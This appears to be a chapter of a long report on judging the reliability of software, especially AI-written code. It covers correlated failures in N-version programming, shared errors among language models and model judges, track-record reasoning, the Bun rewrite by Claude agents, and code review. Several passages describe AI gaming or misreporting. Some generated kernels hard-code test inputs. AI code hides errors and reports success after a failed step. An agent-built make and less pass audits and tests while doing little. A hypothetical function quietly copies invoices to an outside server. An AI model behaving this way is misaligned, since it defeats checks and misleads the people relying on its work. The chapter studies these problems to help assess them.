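In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. Engineers have long used similar redundancy to protect hardware, because two power supplies seldom fail at the same time.

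The attraction for software is easy to calculate. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail on one input in a million. The vote goes wrong only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If they fail independently, the probability of this is

$$3p^2-2p^3\approx 3\times10^{-12}.$$

If the three versions fail independently, the system has about one chance in 93 million of failing in an hour at one input a second. Testers could calculate that figure from the versions' one-in-a-million failure rates, and would need only about three million passes per version to support those rates. But if all three versions fail on exactly the same inputs, the chance of failure in an hour is about one in 280, over 300,000 times higher.

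Butler and Finelli then show why testers cannot avoid measuring the joint failures. The system fails whenever two versions fail together, so

$$P(\text{versions } i \text{ and } j \text{ both fail}) \le P(\text{system fails}).$$

If the system fails less than once in a billion inputs, each pair of versions must fail together less often than that. Unless the versions fail independently, testers cannot calculate the rate of joint failure from the versions' separate records. They have to measure it, which takes as much testing as a single program would need for the same claim. Butler and Finelli think it very unlikely that anyone will find another way to bound the system's failure rate.

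Even a 100-year test could miss failures that versions share. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and pairs fail together once in 10 million hours. The test would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Testers who took this as proof that the versions fail independently would claim a failure rate of about three in 10 billion hours, which is over 300 times too low.

As with single programs, this obstacle is smaller for fast functions. The payment company could directly measure a joint failure probability of three in a trillion with a trillion passed tests. If each run takes a millisecond, 1,000 cores could run all three versions on a trillion invoices in 35 days.

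### Why separately written programs share failures

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The two groups did not communicate, and each version had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment. On a million random inputs, the average failure rate was 0.07%. Joint failures were so much more common than independence predicts that Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

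Eckhardt and Lee explained how this can happen without any copying. Some inputs are harder than others, and programmers tend to find the same ones hard. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written version fails on input x. Two versions written separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)², and averaging over all inputs gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

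The first term is what independence predicts, and the second measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. The prediction is therefore right only if every input is equally hard. Suppose that 99% of the company's invoices are easy and 1% are in unusual currencies:

| Invoices | Share | Chance that one version fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 0 | 0 |
| Unusual currency | 1% | 10% | 1% |
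| All | 100% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Independence predicts that both versions fail on one invoice in a million. The true figure is one in 10,000.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions produced by different kinds of development, with difficulties θ_A and θ_B. The extra term is then the covariance of θ_A and θ_B, which can be negative. If an agent makes mistakes only with unusual currencies and a human programmer only with leap-day due dates, no invoice that involves just one of these will make both versions fail, and the two can fail together less often than independence predicts. Choosing developers who find different things hard is therefore more valuable than just having them work separately.

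### Versions that agents write

N-version programming used to be expensive because it meant paying several teams, but an agent can write another version cheaply. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the interceptor experiment with agents from five systems, writing in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the same kind of 200-test screen. When these 48 versions were run on a million inputs, 27 never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

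Most of the shared failures came from one geometric calculation. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages. When two versions in different languages both had failures, more than half of such pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

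Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups had none. But one very bad version accounts for over half of all the single-version failures, and the other 47 average only 173. The groups that failed did so on about 416 inputs on average, close to the worst groups' 419. So voting made the shared fault less likely to reach the user, but when the fault did get through, the vote failed about as often as a typical faulty version.

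Ron and colleagues used one specification. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested code from 12 models in five languages on 224 programming-contest problems, in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. A single version that had passed a basic screen solved 88% of the problems completely, a vote of three solved 90% and a vote of five 91%. The improvement was about 44% of what it would have been if the versions had failed independently. When all the versions came from a single model, it was below 30%. Failures overlapped more on boundary cases, such as the largest permitted input, where a second version would be most useful.

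*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* gives more encouraging results. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of programs written by people and by AI on three old contest problems, counting a pair as failing only if both programs failed. The human programs predate AI coding tools. The table gives the average probability that a pair fails for two of the problems, with programs of equal average reliability.

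| Pair | 3n+1 problem, each program failing on 1 in 10,000 | Factovisors problem, each program failing on 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two human programs | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 21 million |
| Two AI programs | 1 in 33 million | 1 in 12 million |
| One of each | 1 in 63 million | 1 in 41 million |
| Independent failures | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 billion |

The mixed pairs did best on both problems, as would be expected from Littlewood and Miller's model, and in a few pools they did better than independent programs would. But the pairs were far from independent on the second problem, and on a third problem human pairs beat AI pairs at the highest reliabilities. The very low probabilities are averages over pools in which most programs passed every test, with at most 5,000 test cases. They reflect how rarely two programs share a fault, and a single leftover fault can change them greatly.

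### Models that share wrong answers

Language models also share errors outside code. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even from different companies, which suggests that better models alone will not solve the problem.

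Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer can mislead people and models alike. Whatever the cause, shared errors make a vote less reliable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them, but there was no way to tell from the vote which model that was.

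A simple formula shows how quickly extra votes lose value. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine models, which makes them worth 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, where independence predicted fewer than one.

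Even this formula can overstate how much a panel helps, because it uses only pairwise correlations. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 67 models and found that, on open-ended mathematics and code, the share of questions every model got wrong was 2.5 to 8.3 times the estimate based on pairwise correlation. No method of choosing among the models' answers can succeed on those questions. On multiple-choice questions, the share was close to zero, even when the content was the same, so a multiple-choice benchmark can make a group of models look more useful than it would be for writing software.

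### A second reviewer

The same arithmetic applies when two models check one artifact. If they wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the faulty answers, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a faulty answer with probability

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) show in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. Suppose each of the company's judges misses 1% of wrong payments. Independent judges would both miss one in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.3, they both miss about one in 330, so adding the second judge makes the check only about three times better.

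Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false statements, reading the models' judgements from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the judgements were read another way. These models made many errors, so much of the overlap would have occurred by chance. For judges that accept only 1% of false statements, nearly all of the overlap comes from the correlation, so reducing the correlation would help more.

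A model used as a judge can also favour work that resembles its own. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models and found that this overrated those less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company as the judge. When both models make the same mistake, the judge marks the answer as right.

Using a reviewer from another company does not guarantee a better review, although these results seem to favour it. When Sion and April replaced their fresh copy of the builder's model with a model from another provider, its tests caught no more of the planted faults than the builder's own tests had. The study compared only one pair of models, so the other model may have been worse at writing tests. Even a second review by the same model can turn up new problems. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports only a 52.2% overlap between the findings of such reviews.

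### Voting and comparing

Whether redundancy helps depends heavily on what the company does when its programs disagree. Suppose it asks for three versions of the payment function, and each has some chance of mishandling yen in the same way. If the company goes with the majority, it pays yen invoices wrongly when at least two versions have the fault. If it instead sends every disagreement to a clerk, a wrong payment goes out only when all three have it.

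| Chance that a version has the fault | Vote gets yen wrong | All three agree on the wrong sum |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% |
| 70% | 78% | 34% |

Voting makes things worse when most versions share the fault, which helps explain how 15 models could do worse than the best one on Colombian law. Comparing the versions and sending disagreements to a clerk is always at least as safe as using one version, provided the clerk gets the answer right. It also adds little work here, because even if the versions disagree on every yen invoice, the clerk has to check only one payment every 40 hours. Systems that must act at once, such as flight controls, cannot wait for a clerk and must rely on the vote.

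Changing the prompt does almost nothing to make versions fail differently. When Nogueira and colleagues asked for unconventional solutions, failures overlapped as much as before. Changing the programming language helps a little in their study and sometimes a great deal in Almeida and colleagues'. Using different models helps more, particularly strong ones, but the quality of each version still matters. In Nogueira and colleagues' results, groups of five versions from one model were right more often than mixed groups (94% against 91%), probably because strong models supplied more of the single-model groups.

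A clearer specification removes a cause of failure that changing models cannot fix. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, an ambiguous rule about comparing angles caused some of the disagreements with the reference program. Almeida and colleagues cite a later experiment with human programmers in which better training, stable specifications and a cleaner procedure greatly reduced joint failures. If the company's instructions omit the fact that some currencies have no hundredths, every version will rest on a guess about how to handle them. Stating the rule, or having someone who knows the payment system write one version, is likely to help more than adding a fourth model.

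The company can measure the result by treating the group as a single artifact. It runs all the versions on the same random invoices, counts how often they agree on a wrong sum, and applies the zero-failure bound to that count. If it uses those results to pick the best group, it needs fresh invoices for the final claim. Comparing the versions also protects the company after testing ends. If two versions treat dinars differently, they will disagree on the first dinar invoice from Kuwait, and the clerk will see the problem before any money goes out.

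## What a model's record on earlier work can show

The company also knows how the agent did on earlier jobs. If its last 200 functions all worked, accepting the next one on that record would take much less effort than testing it on another 60,000 invoices. Engineers have long argued for accepting a product because it comes from a team or method that has always delivered good work.

### From past successes to the next artifact

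In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much such a record can support. Suppose that each project using a method succeeds with the same unknown probability p, where success means that the product meets its reliability requirement. If every p was equally likely at the start, the chance of another success after n successes in n projects is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^{\,n+1}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{\,n}\,dp}=\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

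If a development method has succeeded in ten out of ten projects, an assessor with no prior trust in the method would still estimate one chance in 12 that the next product falls short. An assessor who already trusted the method would estimate a lower chance, but Littlewood and Strigini thought that few development methods had enough evidence to justify that trust.

The rule also assumes that the new project belongs to the same population as the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building a fly-by-wire system, in which computers carry out the pilot's commands. They point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

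With AI, n can be much larger. A human team might finish ten comparable projects in a decade, whereas a coding agent can write 10,000 functions in a few weeks. If all 10,000 were good, the rule would put the chance that the next one is bad at about one in 10,000. But the population also changes faster, because vendors replace models several times a year, teams rewrite their prompts, and people give agents new kinds of tasks. A newer model isn't always safer, as the two Codex models in *TensorBench* showed.

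The company also has to know that the earlier functions were good. If it counts every function that passed its tests as a success, the rule predicts only that the next function will pass its tests.

### Sampling a stream of artifacts

The company can estimate how many of the agent's functions are good by having experts closely examine a random sample. If they examine 300 functions and find no defects, the zero-failure bound applies as it did for invoices, and the company can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the agent's functions are defective. One defective function among the 300 would raise that bound to about 1.6%.

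The rule for past successes gives 301/302, or a 99.7% chance that the next function has no defect. The chance of ten years without a wrong payment is therefore at least 99.7%. By comparison, a 90% prior belief that there were no faults, combined with 60,000 passed tests, supported only 91%. A well-examined sample of the agent's work could supply the prior evidence that conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) needs and that the payment company lacked.

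These figures depend on the experts finding every fault. Faults they overlook weaken the claim in the same way as failures that a test oracle misses.

The 1% is also an average over everything the agent writes. Suppose one function in 100 handles foreign currencies, and the agent gets half of those wrong and all other functions right. Then 0.5% of its functions are defective, and a random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing no defective functions. The company could correctly claim that fewer than 1% of the functions are defective, but its next currency function would have a 50% chance of being wrong. To rely on the agent's record for currency functions, the company has to sample those functions separately.

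A clean sample also doesn't show which of the unexamined functions are defective, or how serious the defects are. A defect might be a one-cent rounding error or a payment of ten times what the company owes.

The share of functions the company must examine depends on how long the population stays the same. Suppose it receives 1,000 functions before the vendor changes the model. If it examines 300 and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident that at most eight of the other 700 are defective. But that means examining nearly a third of the functions, then starting again with the next model.

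### Ten Linux utilities written again

Shafique's September 2026 study at the University of Wisconsin provides a small record of this kind by comparing an agent's work with established utilities written by people. The study used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8. Agents turned each utility's manual into a checklist and a set of tests, planned the program, and wrote it in C. Fresh agents then audited it for missing features and security defects. The agents could not see or run the existing utility, although the model may have seen its source code in training. A human operator settled ambiguities in the manuals.

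The researchers reserved fuzzing for the final evaluation and did not let the agents use it. In black-box fuzzing, they ran the programs on 4,280 test cases of random data, about 12 gigabytes in all. In coverage-guided fuzzing, the tool AFL++ started from sample inputs, altered them at random, and kept the alterations that reached new parts of the code. Some of these runs took days. The researchers traced each crash or hang to its cause and counted each cause once per program.

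| Program | Human-written version | AI-written version |
|---|---|---|
| cat (prints files) | none | none |
| dash (command shell) | 2 crashes | none |
| dc (calculator) | 1 hang | 1 hang |
| grep (searches text) | 1 hang | 1 hang |
| less (displays files) | 3 crashes | none |
| make (builds programs) | 1 crash | none |
| ptx (indexes words) | 1 crash, 1 hang | 1 crash, 1 hang |
| strings (finds text in files) | none | none |
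| tac (prints files in reverse) | 1 crash, 1 hang | none |
| tnftp (transfers files) | 7 crashes | 1 crash |
| Total | 15 crashes, 4 hangs | 2 crashes, 3 hangs |

The table qualifies Shafique's conclusion that the AI-written code was more likely to hang. The AI versions had slightly fewer hangs than the human ones, but hangs were a larger share of their failures, three of five compared with four of 19.

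Four of the AI versions' five failures also occurred in the human versions, three of them because both used the same faulty library. The exception was a hang in ptx, caused by a slow algorithm the agent had written. The program ran for more than ten minutes on a 2.6-megabyte file without line breaks.

The AI versions avoided some crashes through better design. The human version of make, for example, crashed when a definition kept referring to itself, whereas the agent had limited how deep such references could go. In other cases the AI version did less. It avoided one crash in dash by rejecting a construct that the human version tries to process. It avoided another in tnftp because it never sets a character encoding, which also makes it silently discard accented letters typed at its prompt.

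Fuzzing did not count these omissions as failures because it detected only crashes and hangs. A program that printed an error message and stopped on every input would get a perfect score. At one point the agents' version of make had passed more than 20 audits and all the tests the agents had written for it, yet it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers discovered this when they tried to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages with it. Repairs took about a week more. The AI version of less accepted 11 options and then ignored them. This problem went unnoticed through four audits and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed.

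Six of the ten AI versions had no failures under fuzzing, compared with two of the human ones. For s successes in n projects, the rule becomes (s + 1)/(n + 2), which gives a 58% chance that an eleventh utility would have no failures. That prediction is reasonable for another well-documented Linux tool built with the same model, workflow and operator. It is much weaker for a payment function whose rules an accountant knows but has mostly not written down.

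### Replacing a program that works

When an agent rewrites an existing program, the old program's record may also be useful. An assessor might argue that the new program must be good because the old one was good and the new one is no worse. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses CBI to find out what this argument supports. The assessor in the paper states a bound on the old program's probability of failure on demand (pfd) and a probability that the new program's pfd is no higher.

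In the table, the assessor is 99% confident that the old program's pfd is at most one in 1,000, and 90% confident that the new program is no worse. In the last column, the assessor also believes there is a 50% chance that the old program is fault-free. Each entry is the highest expected pfd for the new program consistent with these beliefs.

| Clean tests of the new program | Without the fault-freeness belief | With it |
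|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 9 |
| 10 | 1 in 195 | 1 in 213 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 960 | 1 in 2,800 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 27,000 |

Before testing, the 10% doubt matters most, because a new program that is worse might always fail. Passing ten tests mostly rules that out. But the claim never gets better than one in 1,000 without the belief in fault-freeness, however many tests the new program passes, because a program that is "no worse" may be exactly as bad. The claim keeps improving if that belief is included, because a program that is no worse than a fault-free one must also be fault-free, so there is at least a 40% chance that both are.

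A common shortcut is to use the assessor's full distribution for the old program's probability of failure on demand (pfd) as the prior for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues show that this is too optimistic, even if the new program is certainly no worse than the old one. In one of their examples, the old program's pfd averages about one in 1,000. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the shortcut gives the new program an expected pfd of one in 112,000, whereas the worst case is one in 38,000. The figures differ because the new program might be only slightly better than the old one in the cases where the old one is bad, and it takes more tests to rule out a mediocre program than a bad one.

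Littlewood and colleagues knew of no real case in which anyone had quantified their confidence that a replacement was no worse than the original. The Wisconsin study allows a rough estimate. None of its ten AI versions had more failures than the human version, so the rule for past successes gives a probability of 11/12, or 92%, that the same will be true of the next rewrite. This estimate covers only crashes and hangs under fuzzing, so a version of make that couldn't build real software might well have counted as a success.

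### Extending a record of safe operation

An assessor can also build confidence in a new program from its own use, starting on a small scale. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how quickly that use can safely grow, with self-driving vehicles as their example. The assessor states the probability that the program has no faults. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) then gives a "confidence horizon", the amount of further operation for which the chance of no failure stays above a chosen level.

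The horizon is a fixed multiple of the failure-free operation so far. For a 95% chance of no failure, the multiple is 0.2 for an assessor who started out 50% sure that the system was fault-free, 1 for one who started out 82% sure, and 5 for one who started out 92% sure. If the payment company were 92% sure at the start that its function was fault-free, it could process another 300,000 invoices, or 250 days' worth, after the first 60,000 were correct. If those were also correct, it could then process another 1.8 million.

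The horizon is shorter in calendar time if the number of copies is growing. If new vehicles enter service at a constant rate, the total operation after time t grows with t². For a multiple of k, the horizon h therefore satisfies

$$(t+h)^2=(k+1)\,t^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad h=\left(\sqrt{k+1}-1\right)t.$$

If k is 5, one year of safe operation supports about another year and a half. Five years supports another 7.2 years, or 5.8 if the production rate doubles at that point.

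Software can spread much faster than vehicles. Suppose a new program runs without failure on 1,000 machines for a month, and k is again 5. The horizon is then 5,000 machine-months, which a million machines would reach in less than four hours.

The method assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Bishop and colleagues expect this to hold for a vehicle in a mine but not for consumer cars that get frequent upgrades. For those cars, the manufacturer would have to show that each upgrade doesn't make the car less safe.

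### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in 2025. Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

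The Zig version of Bun had persistent memory errors, such as using memory after releasing it. Rust's compiler rejects many of these before the program can run. The agents translated 1,448 files into Rust as literally as they could, and at least two other agents reviewed each change with instructions to find its faults. Agents then worked on getting the new code to pass Bun's existing test suite, which contains a million assertions. The tests are in TypeScript, so the team could run them on either version.

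The reviewing agents caught bugs that the compiler had accepted. In one case, the new code passed a block of memory to another library to release later, but also released it immediately. The library would then have used memory that was no longer valid and released it a second time.

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), Kelley, the creator of Zig, asks why a test suite that had missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be sufficient for a million lines of new, unreviewed code. On earlier testing, Sumner writes that the team fuzzed Bun around the clock, whereas Kelley writes that the team had said it wasn't fuzzing anything. Kelley had fallen out with Sumner and is not neutral, but the question is a good one, because the Zig version had been through the same suite and Sumner lists 13 memory bugs and similar faults that the team fixed in a single release. Passing the suite is therefore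 weak evidence that a version has few faults.

Sumner also relies on the compiler's checks, which are good evidence that the Rust version has fewer memory errors, except in code marked "unsafe", where Rust relaxes some of those checks. Sumner planned to reduce this code after the release. A literal translation should otherwise mostly preserve the old behaviour, including its mistakes, though the agents may have added new ones.

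The replacement argument can therefore support a claim that the new Bun is about as reliable as the old one, but hardly more. Nobody could believe that the old version was fault-free, so the claim can't be stronger than the bound for that version. Sumner, however, wanted to improve on the old version. Littlewood and Strigini describe a slower way to build trust, in which engineers change one part at a time and leave each version in use long enough to establish its own record. Sumner decided against an incremental rewrite because it would have added temporary code.

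The new version soon began to build its own record. In July 2026, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Claude Code, which includes Bun, and concluded that the rewrite was already running on millions of devices. Willison noted that the new version was not yet in a regular Bun release, only in preview builds. Much of this early use was therefore through a single application, so it is limited evidence of how Bun will behave in other settings, such as a busy web server.

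Willison's check confirmed that the new version was running but didn't measure how often it failed. The confidence horizon wouldn't help here because it requires a record without failures and a plausible chance that the program has no faults, and a program as large as Bun is unlikely to have either. Bishop and colleagues point out that standard statistics are enough once failures are numerous and their rate is stable. The most useful evidence about the rewrite would be the two versions' crash rates when doing the same work.

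## What reading the artifact adds

Crash rates, test results and track records all describe software from the outside. The payment company could also read the function's code. A person or tool reading the code can find faults that appear only under conditions no test has produced.

### A fault that 10,000 tests miss

Suppose the function looks up each supplier's discount in the company's contract database:

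```python
def amount_to_pay(invoice):
    try:
        discount = contracts.discount_for(invoice.supplier)
    except Exception:
        discount = 0
    return invoice.amount * (1 - discount)
```

The company tests it on 10,000 random invoices, using a copy of the database that always responds. Every sum is right, which supports 95% confidence in a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below about one in 3,300. But the live database times out on one lookup in 500. When that happens, the function discards the error, sets the discount to zero and pays the full amount. If half the invoices carry a discount, the true pfd is one in 1,000, and a wrong payment goes out every 20 hours on average.

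Ten million more tests against the same copy would all pass, because no invoice triggers the fault. Anyone who reads the code and asks what happens when a lookup fails will find it in the line "discount = 0". A 25-day trial on live invoices would expose it too, though probably not if the database failed only once a year.

Reading also exposes branches that the tests never reached, such as a special rule that applies to one invoice in 100,000. A coverage tool can list the lines that did not run, but someone still has to decide whether they are correct.

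Sometimes the code recognises particular inputs, as four of the QR kernels did. A reader who finds a stored list of invoice numbers and sums knows that the test results don't show how the function handles other invoices. The function might also have more access than it needs. It could return correct sums while copying the invoices to an outside server, and a test that compares sums would not detect this. Testers can block the network and log attempts to use it, but this catches only attempts made during the tests. Reading the code also shows what else the function could attempt.

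Peer review of scientific papers resembles black-box testing, because referees usually judge the reported results without opening the code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature journals, and some of the AI reviewers had read the papers' code. One scientist wrote that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code and that, if the AI was right, the paper's core data were wrong.

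Some faults are invisible even to a careful reader of the artifact. Shaw describes an engineer whose software measured semiconductor wafers and collected some data only for its own use. Other teams' programs had come to depend on that data, which a reader could not have learned from the software's own code. When the engineer changed the data, those teams complained.

### Code that conceals its own failures

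AIRA, the inspection framework that Parris tested on AI-written and human-written files, looks for code like the discount lookup. It has 15 checks, 13 of them automated by a scanner. The checks cover code that suppresses errors, reports success after a critical step has failed, relaxes its safeguards outside live use, or repeats a write without making sure that it takes effect only once.

Parris suggests that training causes these patterns. People rate a program that returns something above one that crashes, so models may learn to hide errors. The excess of serious findings in AI-written files appeared in all three languages Parris compared. It was concentrated in error handling, where the scanner flagged 263 problems in the AI files and 185 in the human ones. The human files had more problems with unsupervised background tasks.

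This is modest evidence that AI code swallows errors more often, but it doesn't tell us anything about the cause. One person proposed the hypothesis, wrote the scanner and set the severity rules. The scanner counts suspicious patterns rather than failures, and the files may have had different purposes. In an earlier comparison of 300 files of each kind, Python files showed no difference. Comparing a model before and after training on human feedback would test the explanation directly, but Parris has not done this.

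Evidence about actual bugs suggests the opposite. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs to the changes that introduced them and found that agents' merged pull requests introduced bugs less often than human ones did, although the difference was statistically significant in only one quarter. AIRA is therefore more useful as a list of things to look for than as evidence that AI code is worse.

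### How reading can reduce testing

Reading the code can also make each test more informative. Suppose 99% of the company's invoices are in dollars, and a reader establishes that for any given discount the function computes the payment as ax + b, where x is the invoice amount and a and b are fixed. The correct payment is also a straight-line function of the amount. Two straight lines that agree at two points agree everywhere, so two correct answers at different amounts show that the function is correct for every dollar invoice with that discount. If the company has ten discount rates, 20 tests cover 99% of its invoices.

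Only the other invoices then need statistical testing. If they make up a share r of use, and the function passes n random tests drawn from them, the company can claim with 95% confidence that

$$\text{pfd} \le r\cdot\frac{3}{n}.$$

When r is 1%, a claim of one failure in 10,000 needs 300 such tests. Adding the 20 tests on dollar invoices brings the total to 320, instead of 30,000.

The saving holds only if no other line treats some dollar invoices differently, whether through a branch, a lookup table, stored data or a library. The computer's arithmetic must also follow the formula. If the function stores cents in an ordinary 32-bit integer, for example, it fails once amounts reach just under $21.5 million, and two tests at small amounts would not show this. Rounding needs a separate check.

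Correct results on some invoices are evidence about the rest of the group only if the same code handles them all and the right answer follows the same rule throughout. Correct dollar payments were no evidence about dinar payments because the right answer for dinars follows a different rule.

The reader can be wrong about any of these conditions. The statistical tests already allow a 5% chance that the company approves a bad function. If there is also a 5% chance that the reader overlooked a special case, the total risk could be as high as 10%. More tests on the unusual invoices would not reduce the reader's share of that risk. A machine-checked proof could replace the reader's judgement on some of these conditions.

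Reading can also be used less ambitiously, to decide where to test. In *Following Dragons* (2026), a language model picked out the security concerns in 234 code review comments, found the functions involved and marked them for a fuzzer. The fuzzer then found 47 bugs, compared with 31 when people did the same preparation. This use is safer because a mistaken comment wastes some testing but doesn't weaken the final claim.

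### How well people find faults

Michael Fagan introduced formal code inspection at IBM in 1976 as a six-stage process, from planning to follow-up. Most teams now use a lighter form, in which a colleague comments on each change. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) cites Microsoft research concluding that such reviews rarely catch deep logic errors and are mainly valuable for sharing knowledge and keeping code maintainable. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites another study, which found that only about 15% of the changes resulting from review affected what the code did.

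Those studies describe what reviewers said and changed. Measuring what reviewers missed requires material with known faults. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion that a language model had written about the function's result. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what guessing would achieve. They were equally confident in both cases.

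If one assertion in ten were wrong, about 7% of those that passed this review would still be wrong. Written explanations did not help overall, and poor ones made programmers more confident than no explanation did. Judging an assertion is a narrower task than reviewing a program, but these functions were short exercises, and a reader has to keep much more in mind with real code.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a survey in which 65% of respondents initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. It is less clear whether this distrust makes reviewers read better. Khojah and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. All the code was human-written, but the experimenters labelled some of it as AI-written. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at the code labelled as AI-written but did not scan it more thoroughly.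 The study did not measure whether they found more of the faults planted in the code.

Reviewers may also become less suspicious over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and the effort they put into comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Over the same period, approval of human code in those projects fell. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found that approval still rose with experience after allowing for the date and the size of the change, but did not find the predicted drop in comment effort. Rising approval doesn't prove that reviewers missed more faults, since they may have learned to get better code from the agents.

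Developers report that their reviews have become shallower. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Among those who compared their work with the time before AI-assisted coding, 47% said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, and 19% said they did so less often. In the same group, 40% said subtly incorrect code had become more common, and 26% said it had become less common. One interviewee described an AI fix that solved its problem but broke how nearly everyone viewed their mail, which the team noticed only after accepting the fix.

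Agarwal and colleagues propose an explanation in their July 2026 synthesis. They collected 38,709 blog posts and Reddit threads, used language models to code a sample of 3,100, and built a causal theory from the coded sample, largely by hand. In this theory, a heavier load leads reviewers to skim, and polished code makes them less vigilant. As one practitioner put it, "Plausible violations are harder to catch than obvious ones." Reviewers who skim also understand less of the code, which makes their next review worse.

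Agarwal and colleagues present their theory of what practitioners believe as a proposal for others to test. Their sources over-represent vocal early adopters and include vendors' advocacy, and AI may have written some of them. The theory's most useful claim is that whether AI makes review better or worse depends on the reviewers' expertise and on how the team organises the work.

### How well AI reviewers and static tools find faults

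AI reviewers do not tire, but they still miss many faults, particularly those that tests have already missed. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models the 90 Django patches described earlier, 55 of which were wrong despite passing their original tests. The models worked at three effort settings and could read the whole project and run their own tests.

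| Model | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | At medium effort | At high effort | Correct patches rejected at high effort | Cost per review at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 6% | $0.12 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 9% | $0.05 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 11% | under $0.01 |

Shen and colleagues estimate that about 17% of the Django patches that pass the original tests are wrong. Review by Opus at high effort would lower that to about 9% of the accepted patches, at a cost of 12 cents. The true figures may be lower, because for 32 of the 55 patches counted as wrong, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stronger test checked. Repeating the review is unlikely to help much, because when Opus reviewed 20 of the patches again at high effort, it gave the same verdict every time.

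*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 real changes, each known to have introduced a defect. The best reviewers found about a third of the defects, although the models were older, such as GPT-5.2. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8%, yet 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judges a reviewer by how sensible its comments look could therefore badly overestimate how many defects it finds.

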